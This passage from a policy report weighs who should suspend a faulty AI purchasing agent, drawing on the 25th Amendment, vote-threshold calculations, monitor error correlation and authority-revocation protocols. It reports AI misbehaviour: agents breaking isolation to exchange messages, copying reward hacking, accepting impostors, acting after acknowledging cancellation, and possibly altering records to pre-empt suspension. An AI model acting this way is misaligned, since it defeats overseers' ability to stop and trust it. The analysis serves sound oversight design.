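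Bauer wants Congress to create a body of this kind before a crisis. If Congress waited for a disputed declaration, it would have about three weeks both to design the body and to settle the dispute. He also wants Congress to question the vice president, under subpoena if necessary. Members could ask whether a protocol exists, whether it provides for independent doctors, and what the vice president thinks "inability" covers. Bauer doubts that the president or vice president could claim a privilege against answering, though he accepts that the courts might have to decide.

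The practical obstacle is that the president can veto a law creating a body to assess him. Dayen and Tkacik, writing in *The American Prospect* in April 2026, note that overriding the veto would take more votes than an impeachment and would only create the body. Bauer replies that a president who vetoed the law while under suspicion would weaken the case for his own fitness. That seems optimistic, because the president's supporters would probably believe him if he called the law a partisan trap.

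The Congressional Research Service also reports a concern that letting outsiders judge the president's fitness would violate the separation of powers. This objection is weak against a body that the Constitution expressly lets Congress create, but it is stronger if party leaders in Congress choose the members, as in Raskin's bill. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Section 4 should be hard to use. It calls the procedure "unavoidably antidemocratic" and prefers other tools, such as the Senate's power to reject appointments.

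Cato's argument doesn't apply to a purchasing agent, because nobody elected it. Bauer's proposals would be easy for a hospital to adopt. The hospital can appoint outsiders before anything goes wrong, and its board can ask each officer once a year how they would decide whether to suspend the agent.

### The candidates for an AI agent

Perez finds that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic AI system, but none can stop all of it. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element for fraud, deepfakes and similar harms was mostly legal authority. For physical harms and agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop.

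A declaring body therefore needs the right to act and a way to put its decision into effect. Its members must also be able to see what the agent is doing, have no stake that distorts their judgement, and be safe from dismissal by people who profit from the agent. The comparison of candidates below is original to this report.

The *deployer's officers* are the closest equivalent to a cabinet. In the hospital, the head of pharmacy can check the shelves and the head of finance can check the payments. The officers can cancel every credential the hospital has issued, but they have no control over the model. If they make a declaration, their staff must do the agent's work by hand, and whoever recommended buying the agent must admit that it failed. The chief executive, whose budget benefits from the agent, can dismiss all of them. They may well hesitate, since even people with clear authority and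 a duty to act often don't. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach becomes unstable, but a study Perez cites found that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

The *provider* knows the model best and hears about faults from its other customers, but it can't count the boxes in the hospital's stockroom. It can stop running the model for one customer, but without finer controls it may have to stop it for everyone, as Anthropic did after a government directive in June 2026. A provider loses revenue and reputation if it declares its own product incapacitated. It could also abuse the power, such as by citing safety in a dispute over unpaid fees. The hospital can end the contract, but the provider would still control the servers that run the model.

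A *regulator* has no sales at stake, and neither the hospital nor the provider can dismiss it. It usually sees less than the people on site and finds out later. The statute determines what it can switch off, and older safety laws vary widely. According to Perez, a federal workplace inspector in the United States who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first ask a court. The federal environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to 60 days when a lawsuit is impracticable. Regulators also have incentives, because the public will blame them for failing to prevent a disaster or for cutting off a hospital's supplies without good reason.

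An *independent evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests AI systems. It can see what its contract allows and normally can't switch anything off. A provider or hospital that pays for the work can decline to hire the evaluator again, so an evaluator may lose clients if it often recommends suspension, though it may also lose its reputation if it misses a serious fault. The hospital could reduce the financial pressure by paying in advance for a fixed term and letting only its board end the contract.

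*Infrastructure firms*, such as the cloud company whose machines run the model and the bank that makes the payments, are better suited to carrying out a declaration than to making one. Either can cut the agent off without its cooperation, and Perez proposes that public authorities should have an emergency power to order a stop at this level. But the cloud company sees computing load and network traffic, which it cannot use to check whether the wards have gloves. Closing the provider's account would also stop other customers' agents. The bank can see and refuse payments, but it cannot see what is in the stockroom. Both firms would lose fees and might face a lawsuit. A hospital can move its business elsewhere, but not quickly.

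*Anyone present* can stop an escalator by pressing its stop button. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its buttons because it feared pranksters would injure people.

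A nurse who learns that the agent has cancelled next week's anaesthetics may be the only person who knows. She gains nothing by raising the alarm, and her manager can dismiss her. But stopping all purchasing could do far more harm than stopping an escalator, and she can't see the agent's several hundred other orders. California's refinery rules, written after a fire at Chevron's Richmond plant in 2012, offer a compromise. As Perez describes them, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

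*Another AI system* could read every order the agent places, at any hour, and block a payment almost instantly. Some aircraft have automatic systems that can take control from the crew. A monitoring model has no salary to lose, but it would have the vice president's conflict of interest if it took over the purchasing during a suspension. The deployer can also adjust the monitor or switch it off without telling anyone. A forged invoice that fools the agent may fool a monitor built on the same model, and the two systems might cooperate. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up. A monitor can reasonably hold a suspicious payment for an hour and call a person, but it should not sign a declaration.

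### How existing laws divide the power

The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop a high-risk system among four actors. One is the deployer, with its duty to suspend. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to interrupt it. The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules. If the firms don't act, national market surveillance authorities can restrict the system or order it off the market. But the Act doesn't settle who decides if, for example, a hospital's overseer wants to stop an agent and the head of purchasing objects.

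Korea's emergency shutdown operates only when the head of a central administrative agency requests it, so someone inside a firm who sees the danger first would have to persuade an agency to act. Vietnam's law divides the task between the provider and the state.

Perez finds no AI-specific law in the United States that lets anyone halt a running system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and each would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on licensing, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs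 and Celeste Maloy, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

These bills deal mainly with models and their developers, but the hospital's problem may be limited to its own agent. If the agent starts sending half its orders to one distributor because of something in its stored notes, the same model may be working well for thousands of other customers. A regulator would then have no reason to block the model, and the hospital would still need its own people to suspend the agent.

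### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, as Perez recounts. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope.

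These evaluators could become something like Section 4's "other body". They avoid the main weakness of Raskin's commission because they are outsiders who can watch the models being built and used instead of arriving for one examination. They can also publish what they find. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

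The terms the companies announced cover access and publication, so an evaluator who concludes that a model is dangerous can warn the company and the public but can't suspend the model. Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order a bank to stop what it is doing, and no such agency backs METR. The evaluators' presence inside the companies also depends on agreements with those companies. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, but a developer that hires its own auditor can choose a different one next time.

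A company could give its evaluators more influence without letting them stop a product on their own. It could count their written finding of incapacity as one of the signatures on a declaration, or require its officers to meet within a day of such a finding and record their decision. Even then, employees may talk less freely to evaluators who can help shut down their project. Evaluators at the provider would also still know nothing about the hospital's stockroom, so a deployer would need its own outsider.

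### Prove who sent the declaration

When the vice president writes to the Speaker of the House, the Speaker knows the sender and can telephone to check. An AI agent may have much less evidence of who sent a message. When the stranger copied the owner's display name, the agent accepted him as the owner "primarily from the display name and conversational tone, without performing additional verification", according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), which Perez quotes. An agent that obeys any plausible order to stop gives pranksters and competitors a power that Section 4 reserves for the vice president and at least eight department heads acting together.

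A fraudster is more likely to forge an order restoring the agent's authority than one suspending it. If officers suspended the hospital's agent because a fraudster controlled it, a forged restoration order would give the fraudster access to $2 million a day again.

The hospital's officers should therefore send their declaration to the bank and the other services that check the agent's credentials. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because it may obey an impostor or ignore a genuine order. Each officer can sign the declaration with a secret digital key, and the bank can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge the signature. The declaration should name the agent, describe the scope of the suspension, and include the time and a serial number so that nobody can reuse an old one. Neale suggests that the two officers of Congress might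 formally acknowledge a presidential declaration. An acknowledgement from the bank would be even more useful, because the hospital's officers would then know that the payments had stopped.

The keys must be on devices the agent can't reach, and the officers should discuss the declaration on a channel the agent can't read. An agent with access to the finance office's email could learn about a planned suspension, just as a president could learn of one from a cabinet secretary who leaked it. The agent might then make payments early or alter its records.

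Strict checks can also block a suspension in a genuine emergency. If the head of pharmacy is travelling without her key, the bank could call her on a number it already has and suspend the agent for an hour or two on her word. A mistaken suspension of that length would delay some deliveries. The bank should require stronger proof for a longer suspension, and at least as much to restore the agent's access.

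### A declaring body for the hospital

The hospital's declaring body could have five members: the heads of finance, pharmacy, information security and patient safety, and one outsider appointed by the board for a fixed term. The outsider might be an evaluator or a purchasing expert from another hospital group. No member should have a veto, because an absent or timid member could then block the others. Each officer should name in writing a deputy who may sign in their absence, so that nobody has to argue during an emergency about whether an acting officer may sign.

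This leaves out the head of purchasing, who probably knows the agent better than anyone. By the reasoning of Section 4's drafters, that knowledge is an excellent qualification. But the head of purchasing also runs the agent, takes credit for its savings, and would take over its work during a suspension. These interests conflict, and it would be hard to tell which of them motivated a vote. The five members should consult purchasing when they have time, but they shouldn't need its consent.

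People without a vote, such as a nurse, a supplier or the bank, may report a problem, and the members must meet the same day if the report describes possible serious harm. The hospital's contract should require the provider to tell it about relevant faults learned from other customers. The provider would keep its power to stop running the model, and regulators would keep their legal powers.

The strongest objection is that four of the five members still work for the chief executive. She can dismiss them, as a president can dismiss a cabinet, and may want to if she has staked her reputation on the agent. She may also be able to abolish the procedure, which no president can do to Section 4. The one outsider can't make up for this alone. A body of only outsiders would be safer from her, but it might take days to learn what the head of pharmacy already knew on Monday.

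The hospital can give the four officers some protection. Its rules can require the board's approval to dismiss any of them during a suspension, and can keep a signature valid after the person who gave it has left. Its contract with the bank can list the people entitled to sign and require 30 days' notice of any change. An officer dismissed for good reason could then still sign for up to a month, which is tolerable if one signature isn't enough for a declaration. If the board is as attached to the agent as the chief executive is, none of this will help, and only someone outside the hospital, such as the provider, the bank or a regulator, could still stop the agent.

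## Set the number who must agree

The hospital's five-member declaring body can err by leaving an incapacitated agent in charge of 2 million dollars a day or by suspending an agent that is working properly. Requiring more votes for a declaration makes the second error less likely but the first more likely. If one vote is enough, the body will rarely miss a real fault, but it will often halt the hospital's purchasing unnecessarily. If all five members must agree, they will almost never suspend a working agent, but one doubtful member can keep a broken one running.

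The drafters of Section 4 were very worried about suspending a president wrongly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the checks they adopted against political abuse included requiring both the vice president and a cabinet majority to agree, and requiring a two-thirds vote in Congress if there is a dispute. The drafters also acknowledged that the amendment would work only if officials used it in good faith, which no voting rule can guarantee.

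Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, considered the same choice for an AI system that answers to a committee. They suggested that some systems might need all their overseers to agree on a shutdown command, while others might reasonably let any one overseer give it, but they did not specify which systems belong in which group. They warned that overseers who disagree about whether a system is working might shut it down so often that it becomes useless, and that a malicious person could abuse the power to threaten a shutdown. A k-of-n threshold is a middle option, under which a declaration takes effect when at least k of the n members vote for it.

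### One, two or three votes out of five

Suppose each of the five members votes to suspend an incapacitated agent with probability 0.8 and a sound one with probability 0.1. Suppose also that they judge independently, so that, given the agent's true condition, knowing one member's vote doesn't help predict another's. These figures are invented, but a hospital could estimate its own by having the members vote in drills on old purchasing records, some with planted faults.

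When the agent is incapacitated, all five members miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. A one-vote rule therefore detects 0.9997 of real cases. A two-vote rule also fails when exactly one member votes to suspend. Any of the five could be that member, so the probability is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 0.0064. The two probabilities add up to 0.00672, so the detection rate is 0.993. A three-vote rule also fails when exactly two members vote to suspend. There are ten possible pairs, so this adds 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³, or 0.0512, to the probability of failure, and the detection rate falls to 0.942.

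The same steps give the chance of suspending a sound agent. All five members judge it correctly with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.590, so a one-vote rule suspends it with probability 0.410. Exactly one member is wrong with probability 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 0.328, which leaves a 0.081 chance of suspension under a two-vote rule. Exactly two are wrong with probability 10 × 0.1² × 0.9³, or 0.073, which leaves 0.009 under a three-vote rule.

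To choose among these rules, the hospital has to know how common incapacity is and what each error costs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent is incapacitated when the members vote. A missed case costs 100 and a false suspension costs 1, in units of 10,000 dollars. The expected loss is then:

0.05 × 100 × (chance of missing a real case) + 0.95 × 1 × (chance of suspending a sound agent)

For two votes, this is 5 × 0.00672 + 0.95 × 0.08146, which is 0.034 + 0.077, or 0.11. In the last column of the table, a false suspension counts as 20 instead of 1, as it might if the hospital had to cancel operations because nobody had ordered anaesthetics.

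| Votes needed | Detects real incapacity | Suspends a sound agent | Expected loss if a false suspension costs 1 | Expected loss if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.410 | 0.39 | 7.78 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.081 | **0.11** | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.009 | 0.30 | **0.45** |
| 4 | 0.737 | 0.0005 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.00001 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

If a missed case does 100 units of harm, requiring two votes is best when a false suspension does between about 0.1 and 3.7 units, and requiring three is best when it does between about 3.7 and 133. One vote is best only below about 0.1 units, and four only above about 133, when a false suspension does more harm than a missed case.

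Unanimity becomes the best rule only when a false suspension does about 48 times as much harm as a missed case. Few systems can be like that, though one that balances a power grid from second to second might come close. Critch and Krueger, however, regard the danger of a surprise shutdown as a general argument against building AI systems that would cause widespread harm if someone shut them down.

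Even the best rule, which requires two votes, would suspend a sound agent about four times a year if the members voted every week, and about six in ten suspensions would be false. That follows from the 5% figure, since sound agents are much more common than incapacitated ones. The hospital's board should understand this before the first false alarm. Otherwise it will probably blame the people who signed, and they will be slower to sign next time.

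Many committees use a simple majority out of habit. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, compared majority voting with other rules using 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four kinds of checking task, including fact verification and code review. They used half of the items to estimate how often each model erred and the other half to compare the rules. When they set the threshold according to how serious each of the two types of error was, the average loss was about 13% lower than with majority voting. The voters were AI models, but the same reasoning applies to hospital officers.

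The calculation assumes that a member who recognises a fault will vote to suspend. People often hesitate, like the pilots who continue unstable landings. If members acted on only half of their suspicions, sound or mistaken, requiring two votes would catch 66% of real cases. Requiring one vote would then be the best rule when a false suspension counts as a loss of 1, with an expected loss of 0.60 compared with 1.71 for two votes. It would be better for the hospital to address the hesitation directly by requiring each member to record a yes or a no at a meeting, so that nobody can avoid the decision by failing to sign.

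An absent member has the same effect as a no vote. If one of the five seats is empty and a declaration still needs three votes, the probability of detection falls from 0.942 to 0.819. The deputies whom the officers name in advance are therefore important, because they can fill an empty seat.

### The cost of a required signature

Section 4 combines a threshold with the vice president's veto. Suppose the hospital adds its head of purchasing to the procedure with the same veto, and that she is as accurate as everyone else. A declaration now needs her consent as well as three of the five votes.

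The chance of detection is then 0.8 × 0.942, or 0.754. It can never exceed her own 0.8, no matter how many members the hospital adds or how perceptive they are. The chance of a false suspension falls from 0.009 to 0.0009, but the expected loss rises from 0.30 to 1.23 if a false suspension counts as a loss of 1, and from 0.45 to 1.25 if it counts as a loss of 20.

If she instead joined as an ordinary sixth member and three votes were still enough, detection would rise to 0.983 and false suspensions to 0.016, but the expected loss would fall to 0.10 in the cheap case and 0.39 in the expensive one. So the hospital could benefit from her knowledge of the agent, although giving her a veto would hurt it. But these figures depend on her being impartial, and her conflict of interest remains a good reason to consult her without giving her a vote.

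With the same invented probabilities, at least eight of 15 department heads would recognise a president's incapacity 99.6% of the time. Also requiring the vice president's consent would reduce that to 79.7%, almost entirely because the vice president would sometimes miss the problem. The rate could be lower still, because a vice president who sees the problem may refuse to sign. If the vice president signed in only half of the cases they recognised, the rate would fall to about 40%.

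The veto would also add almost no protection if department heads judged independently, because eight of them would wrongly condemn a healthy president only about three times in 100,000. But they attend the same meetings, hear the same rumours and may share a political interest in a change, so eight of them could easily be wrong together. The best defence of the veto is that the vice president could block such a shared mistake. This works only if the vice president's errors differ from the cabinet's, and the vice president probably hears the same rumours.

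### When everyone relies on the same evidence

The hospital's five members have a similar problem if they all read one dashboard fed by the agent's own order log. Suppose the log conceals the fault in one real case out of ten, so no member can see it, while each member still recognises 80% of real cases overall. Under the two-vote rule, the share of real cases that the group misses rises from 0.7% to about 10%. Lowering the threshold to one vote would hardly change this, and neither would adding fifty members who read the same dashboard.

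In the extreme case, the members take their opinions entirely from the dashboard and always vote alike. They then detect 80% of real cases and suspend a sound agent 10% of the time, whatever the threshold. Li and Hai prove more generally that as the correlation between members' errors approaches one, a fixed committee's error rates approach those of a single member at every threshold.

AI monitors tend to make the same mistakes, which limits their value as extra voters, even though they are cheap. When Li and Hai asked one model the same question several times, the median correlation between its runs was 1.00 on their measure, and a majority of three runs was barely better than a single run. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. By Li and Hai's formula, if monitors with that correlation were each right 80% of the time, a majority vote among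 an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one monitor alone.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) expresses the loss in effective votes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) independent ones. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, but Li and Hai's results from July 2026 point to the same conclusion.

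Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it appears to be. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Li and Hai show that unanimity can even be weaker evidence than a split vote if members are more likely to be wrong together than right together. In the hospital, a real but subtle fault might convince only three members, while a corrupted file from the bank could alarm all five at once, so someone should check the file if all five become alarmed within the same ten minutes.

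Monitors may also influence one another directly. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested shifted towards other participants' answers. The models conformed readily when the other answer was close to their own, but hardly at all when the two were far apart. Ten participants were often no more persuasive than five. A monitor that can read the other monitors' verdicts may therefore accept a series of small, plausible errors, even if it would reject a large one.

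The evidence that AI agents copy bad behaviour is stronger. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, as did 2% of the rest.

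Vaid's agents were doing a task rather than judging whether to suspend another agent, so the experiments don't show that monitors would pick up bad judgement from one another in the same way. Not every model copied the cheating, either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the results are a good reason not to count three monitors with a shared record as three votes. They also affect the scope of a declaration, because if one copy of the purchasing agent starts cheating, the officers should examine every copy that has read its work.

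Human members can protect their independence by voting before they learn how the others voted. *Keep Ballots Secret* (2012) compares groups whose members decide separately with groups whose members see earlier votes, and argues that seeing the votes is futile. Members should still share evidence. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, only 12 did, and after two warnings only two did. The head of pharmacy should tell her colleagues that the anaesthetics order has disappeared, but keep her vote to herself until they have cast theirs.

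The members should also each use different evidence, such as bank statements, stock counts or calls to suppliers. Five members who do this will be more useful to the hospital than 20 who watch the same screen.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits sent from England to Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced them but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the case to illustrate how, when many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic among them decides whether it happens.

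In their model, each of N people estimates an action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability p of thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The 0.410 chance of a false suspension under the one-vote rule comes from the same formula, with p at 0.1 and N at 5. If the hospital let any one of 20 people suspend the agent, the chance would be 0.878.

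Requiring every member's consent creates the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic member can block an action that would do good, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, and it accounts for the 0.328 detection rate under unanimity.

They propose that people in this position hold back, and that anyone about to act alone first ask how good the action would look if everyone else had considered it and declined. In one version of their model, each of two people should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half a standard deviation of the errors in their estimates. With four people, the threshold rises to about one standard deviation. This advice is sensible for a person who can suspend the agent alone, but it could do harm under a three-vote rule, which already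 guards against one person's mistake. If caution led each member to vote for suspension in only 60% of real cases instead of 80%, detection would fall from 0.942 to 0.683.

The usual reply to the unilateralist's curse is that mistakes matter much less when people can undo them. Bostrom and colleagues agree that the problem is milder for reversible actions but think it remains, because undoing mistakes takes resources, some of the damage may occur before anyone notices, and two sides may keep reversing each other's decisions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that institutions already control many such mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong considers the risk low where someone can correct a problem easily and quickly. He worries more about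 rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he mentions future AI as an example of all three.

For the hospital, that argument favours letting one person pause the agent, because running a faulty agent could lead to a disaster and a short pause is easy to correct. Suppose a two-hour pause of a sound agent costs 0.05, or 500 dollars. With everything else as before, the expected loss is about 0.02 if one vote is enough and 0.04 if two are needed. This assumes that the other members take over before the pause ends, since a fault that remains after the pause can still cost a million dollars the next day.

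Pauses do more harm when people repeat them. According to Perez, the British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. That is an average of about 19 minutes each, which is tolerable once but not every day. An officer who dislikes the agent could also pause it every morning, and so suspend it indefinitely without anyone else's agreement.

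### Match the number of votes to the scope

On current British train carriages, according to Perez, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. One passenger's judgement is enough to stop the train where a mistaken stop does little harm, but not where it could strand a full train in a tunnel.

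Lido, a cryptocurrency service that pools its users' deposits on the Ethereum network, has used different thresholds for pauses of different scope and length. *Deposit Security Module* lets a single committee member stop new deposits, so that one honest person can prevent a theft even if most of the committee is involved. *Emergency Brakes* describes a broader power that let three of six members pause withdrawals for 11 days. It could be used only once and expired on 1 March 2026. *LIP-28*, a Lido governance proposal, lets five of the same six people extend such a pause indefinitely during a governance dispute. It justifies the higher number on the grounds that the effect lasts longer and the decision is less urgent.

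Lido's members accepted that some pauses would be mistaken. *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle*, a proposal to renew an earlier version of the pause power that was due to expire in May 2024, argues that a false alarm would do limited damage because it would stop only withdrawals, and only temporarily. Lido later set the pause at 11 days, which is twice the time its token holders need to respond, plus one day. This leaves room for a second vote if too few people take part in the first. If token holders don't vote to extend the pause, it ends automatically. Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, which replaced the expiring power, is permanent, but each pause still has a time limit.

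Contracts for AI agents can use the same principle. Blycha and colleagues propose that the parties narrow an agent's authority when ending it completely would cause significant loss, with notice periods they have agreed in advance. A narrower suspension does less harm if it is mistaken, so it needs fewer votes.

In the hospital, any one member could pause a single task, such as payments to one distributor, for 24 hours. If serious harm might follow within hours, one member could stop all the agent's payments for two hours. The same member could not renew either pause, and the whole body would have to meet before either one ended. Two votes would suspend the agent's authority over ordinary supplies, which staff can order by telephone at little cost. Three votes would suspend all its authority, including over anaesthetics and other critical medicines, where a mistake could force the hospital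 to cancel operations.

A narrow pause leaves the agent in control of everything else. If a fraudster is directing the agent and a member pauses payments to one supplier, the fraudster may just use another. A member who suspects outside control should therefore use the two-hour stop and call the others immediately. If three members, working from different evidence, pause three different tasks on the same day, the body should vote that day on whether to suspend the agent entirely.

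## Withdraw the authority at once and keep the system intact

A Section 4 declaration transfers the president's powers almost at once, but instructions the president gave earlier may still be on their way to an embassy or a military base. The Acting President can countermand them, and an official who is unsure can call to check.

Suppose three members of the hospital's declaring body vote to suspend the purchasing agent at ten on a Tuesday morning. No single message will withdraw all of the agent's authority, because it has spent the morning passing parts of that authority to other programs. It may have delegated a price comparison to another agent, queued an order for six that evening, or used its main credential to obtain a second one from a supplier's website. It may also have reserved 200 vials of an anaesthetic, which the supplier will ship when any program confirms the reservation.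 All of these can remain in effect after the purchasing agent stops running.

The ordinary ways of stopping software can leave some of an AI system's authority in place. A confirmed cancellation shows only that some program received the request, and revoking a credential may not revoke others derived from it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six common frameworks for building agents and found that their pause, cancel and timeout commands did not reliably prevent further actions, while a checkpoint outside the framework did.

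### Why a successful shutdown can mislead

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) begins with a case in which someone takes every sensible step to end a grant of authority and wrongly concludes that it has ended. One worker program serves two separate grants, A and B. Work under A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside company. To end A, the person in charge cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the credential that started it, and sees the local program exit. But the message is still in the queue, and the worker can turn the reservation into a purchase when it reads the message.

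A sound method has to shut down everything that depends on A and spare whatever B supports independently. Shutting down everything that ever received work under A would stop the worker, which still has valid work to do under B. But if the worker were left alone, it could finish A's purchase while appearing to act for B.

### The cut and the fences

Zhu and Wang's method starts with a step they call a cut. Each grant has a number, and the credentials and tasks issued under the grant carry that number. To end grant A, the controller makes a permanent record that retires A's current number. After that, nobody can issue, delegate, renew or enlarge authority under that number. The same record fixes the list of services through which the old authority could act and the list of messages sent under it that no receiver has yet dealt with.

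Withdrawing the authority does not stop actions already under way. If the withdrawal happens at 10:00, a program that received its authority at 9:59 still has it at 10:01, and a bank that has not heard about the withdrawal will honour it. Each service therefore has to put up a fence, which checks each request at the last point where the service could still refuse it and rejects any that relies on the retired number.

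The fences will not all take effect at the same instant, because no single operation can cover a bank, a cloud company and a dozen suppliers. Zhu and Wang accept this gap but require a record of what happens in it. If the bank accepts a payment after the cut but before its fence, the payment stands, and the bank must later issue a receipt showing that the payment came before the fence in its own log. Each service relies only on the order of events in its own records, so nobody has to work out whether the bank's clock or the hospital's was right.

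If grant A is withdrawn, work that grant B also authorizes can continue. The service must replace A's authority with B's in one step and for exactly the same operation. A task that needed both grants ends when A is withdrawn.

### Messages in transit and the three verdicts

Checking the services one at a time can still miss something. The hospital's order system may report truthfully that it has nothing left to send, and a supplier may report truthfully that it has received nothing, while an order is travelling between them. Zhu and Wang give every message its own identifier and compare three sets:

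- S, the messages that senders recorded as sent under the old authority
- T, the list of such messages fixed at the cut
- R, the messages that a receiver has accepted into work it is tracking, refused at a fence, or let expire under an enforced deadline

The accounts close only when S = T = R. Comparing totals is not enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged.

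The procedure then gives one of three verdicts. The old authority is *quiescent* if every listed service has its fence, every action accepted before a fence has its receipt and no later use, every remaining task has ended or moved to another grant, and the messages balance. It is *not quiescent* if the evidence shows that something specific is still live, such as an open job, even if other evidence is missing or contradictory. It is *indeterminate* if nobody has found anything live but some of the evidence is missing or contradictory.

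Neither waiting longer nor the agent's assurance that it has stopped can change either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". With some services, a quiescent verdict is never possible. A service with no fence and no way to inspect its pending work may return the same responses whether or not it has a job waiting, so nobody can tell from those responses whether it does.

Zhu and Wang tested the method on 17 cases, and all 17 produced the results they had specified in advance. In the most informative cases, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged an order to cancel it, and then submitted it to a service anyway. The service accepted the late action in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. It refused the action in both cases with a cut and a fence. The fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded an outdated copy of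 the records. A separately written checker gave the same results for all 17 cases and rejected 44 records the researchers had altered to break the rules.

The cases differed only in what the controller did after the worker had scheduled its action, so they are good evidence that the fence stops the action. They provide little evidence of how the method would work in a hospital, because the actions were inert entries in a local file and no real bank, cloud company or supplier took part. Zhu and Wang also prove that the method never wrongly declares an authority quiescent, but the proof assumes that the list of services is complete and that every service on it enforces its fence and reports accurately. The method doesn't reverse anything that happened before a fence went up, and it may never declare the authority quiescent if one service never responds.

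### Forty orders in the queue

The hospital analysis below is original, and its figures are invented. When the officers sign at 10:00 on Tuesday, 40 of the agent's orders are waiting. Twelve are in the hospital's own order system. Eighteen have reached suppliers whose websites check a credential before confirming an order, and six more are on their way to those websites. The last four went by email to a small firm that has no automatic check.

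The hospital withdraws the AI system's authority at 10:00. The hospital's own order system blocks the AI system at 10:01, the bank does so at 10:03, and the suppliers' websites do so at 10:10.

Three of the 12 orders in the hospital's system are for anaesthetics, which the pharmacy may buy on its own authority. A pharmacist reads them and moves them to that authority, and the fence blocks the other nine. Of the 18 orders at the suppliers' websites, five were confirmed before 10:10 and the other 13 were blocked. Two of the six orders in transit arrived in time and were accepted, and the fences blocked the other four. At 10:15 the hospital therefore has 26 blocked orders, three orders under the pharmacy's authority, seven confirmed purchases and four emails whose outcome is unknown.

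The verdict is "indeterminate" until someone reaches the small firm. If the firm says it is packing one of the boxes, the verdict becomes "not quiescent", and a person has to cancel or approve that order. The seven confirmed purchases are ordinary debts. The bank will refuse the agent's payments for them, so a member of staff must pay the suppliers or negotiate a cancellation.

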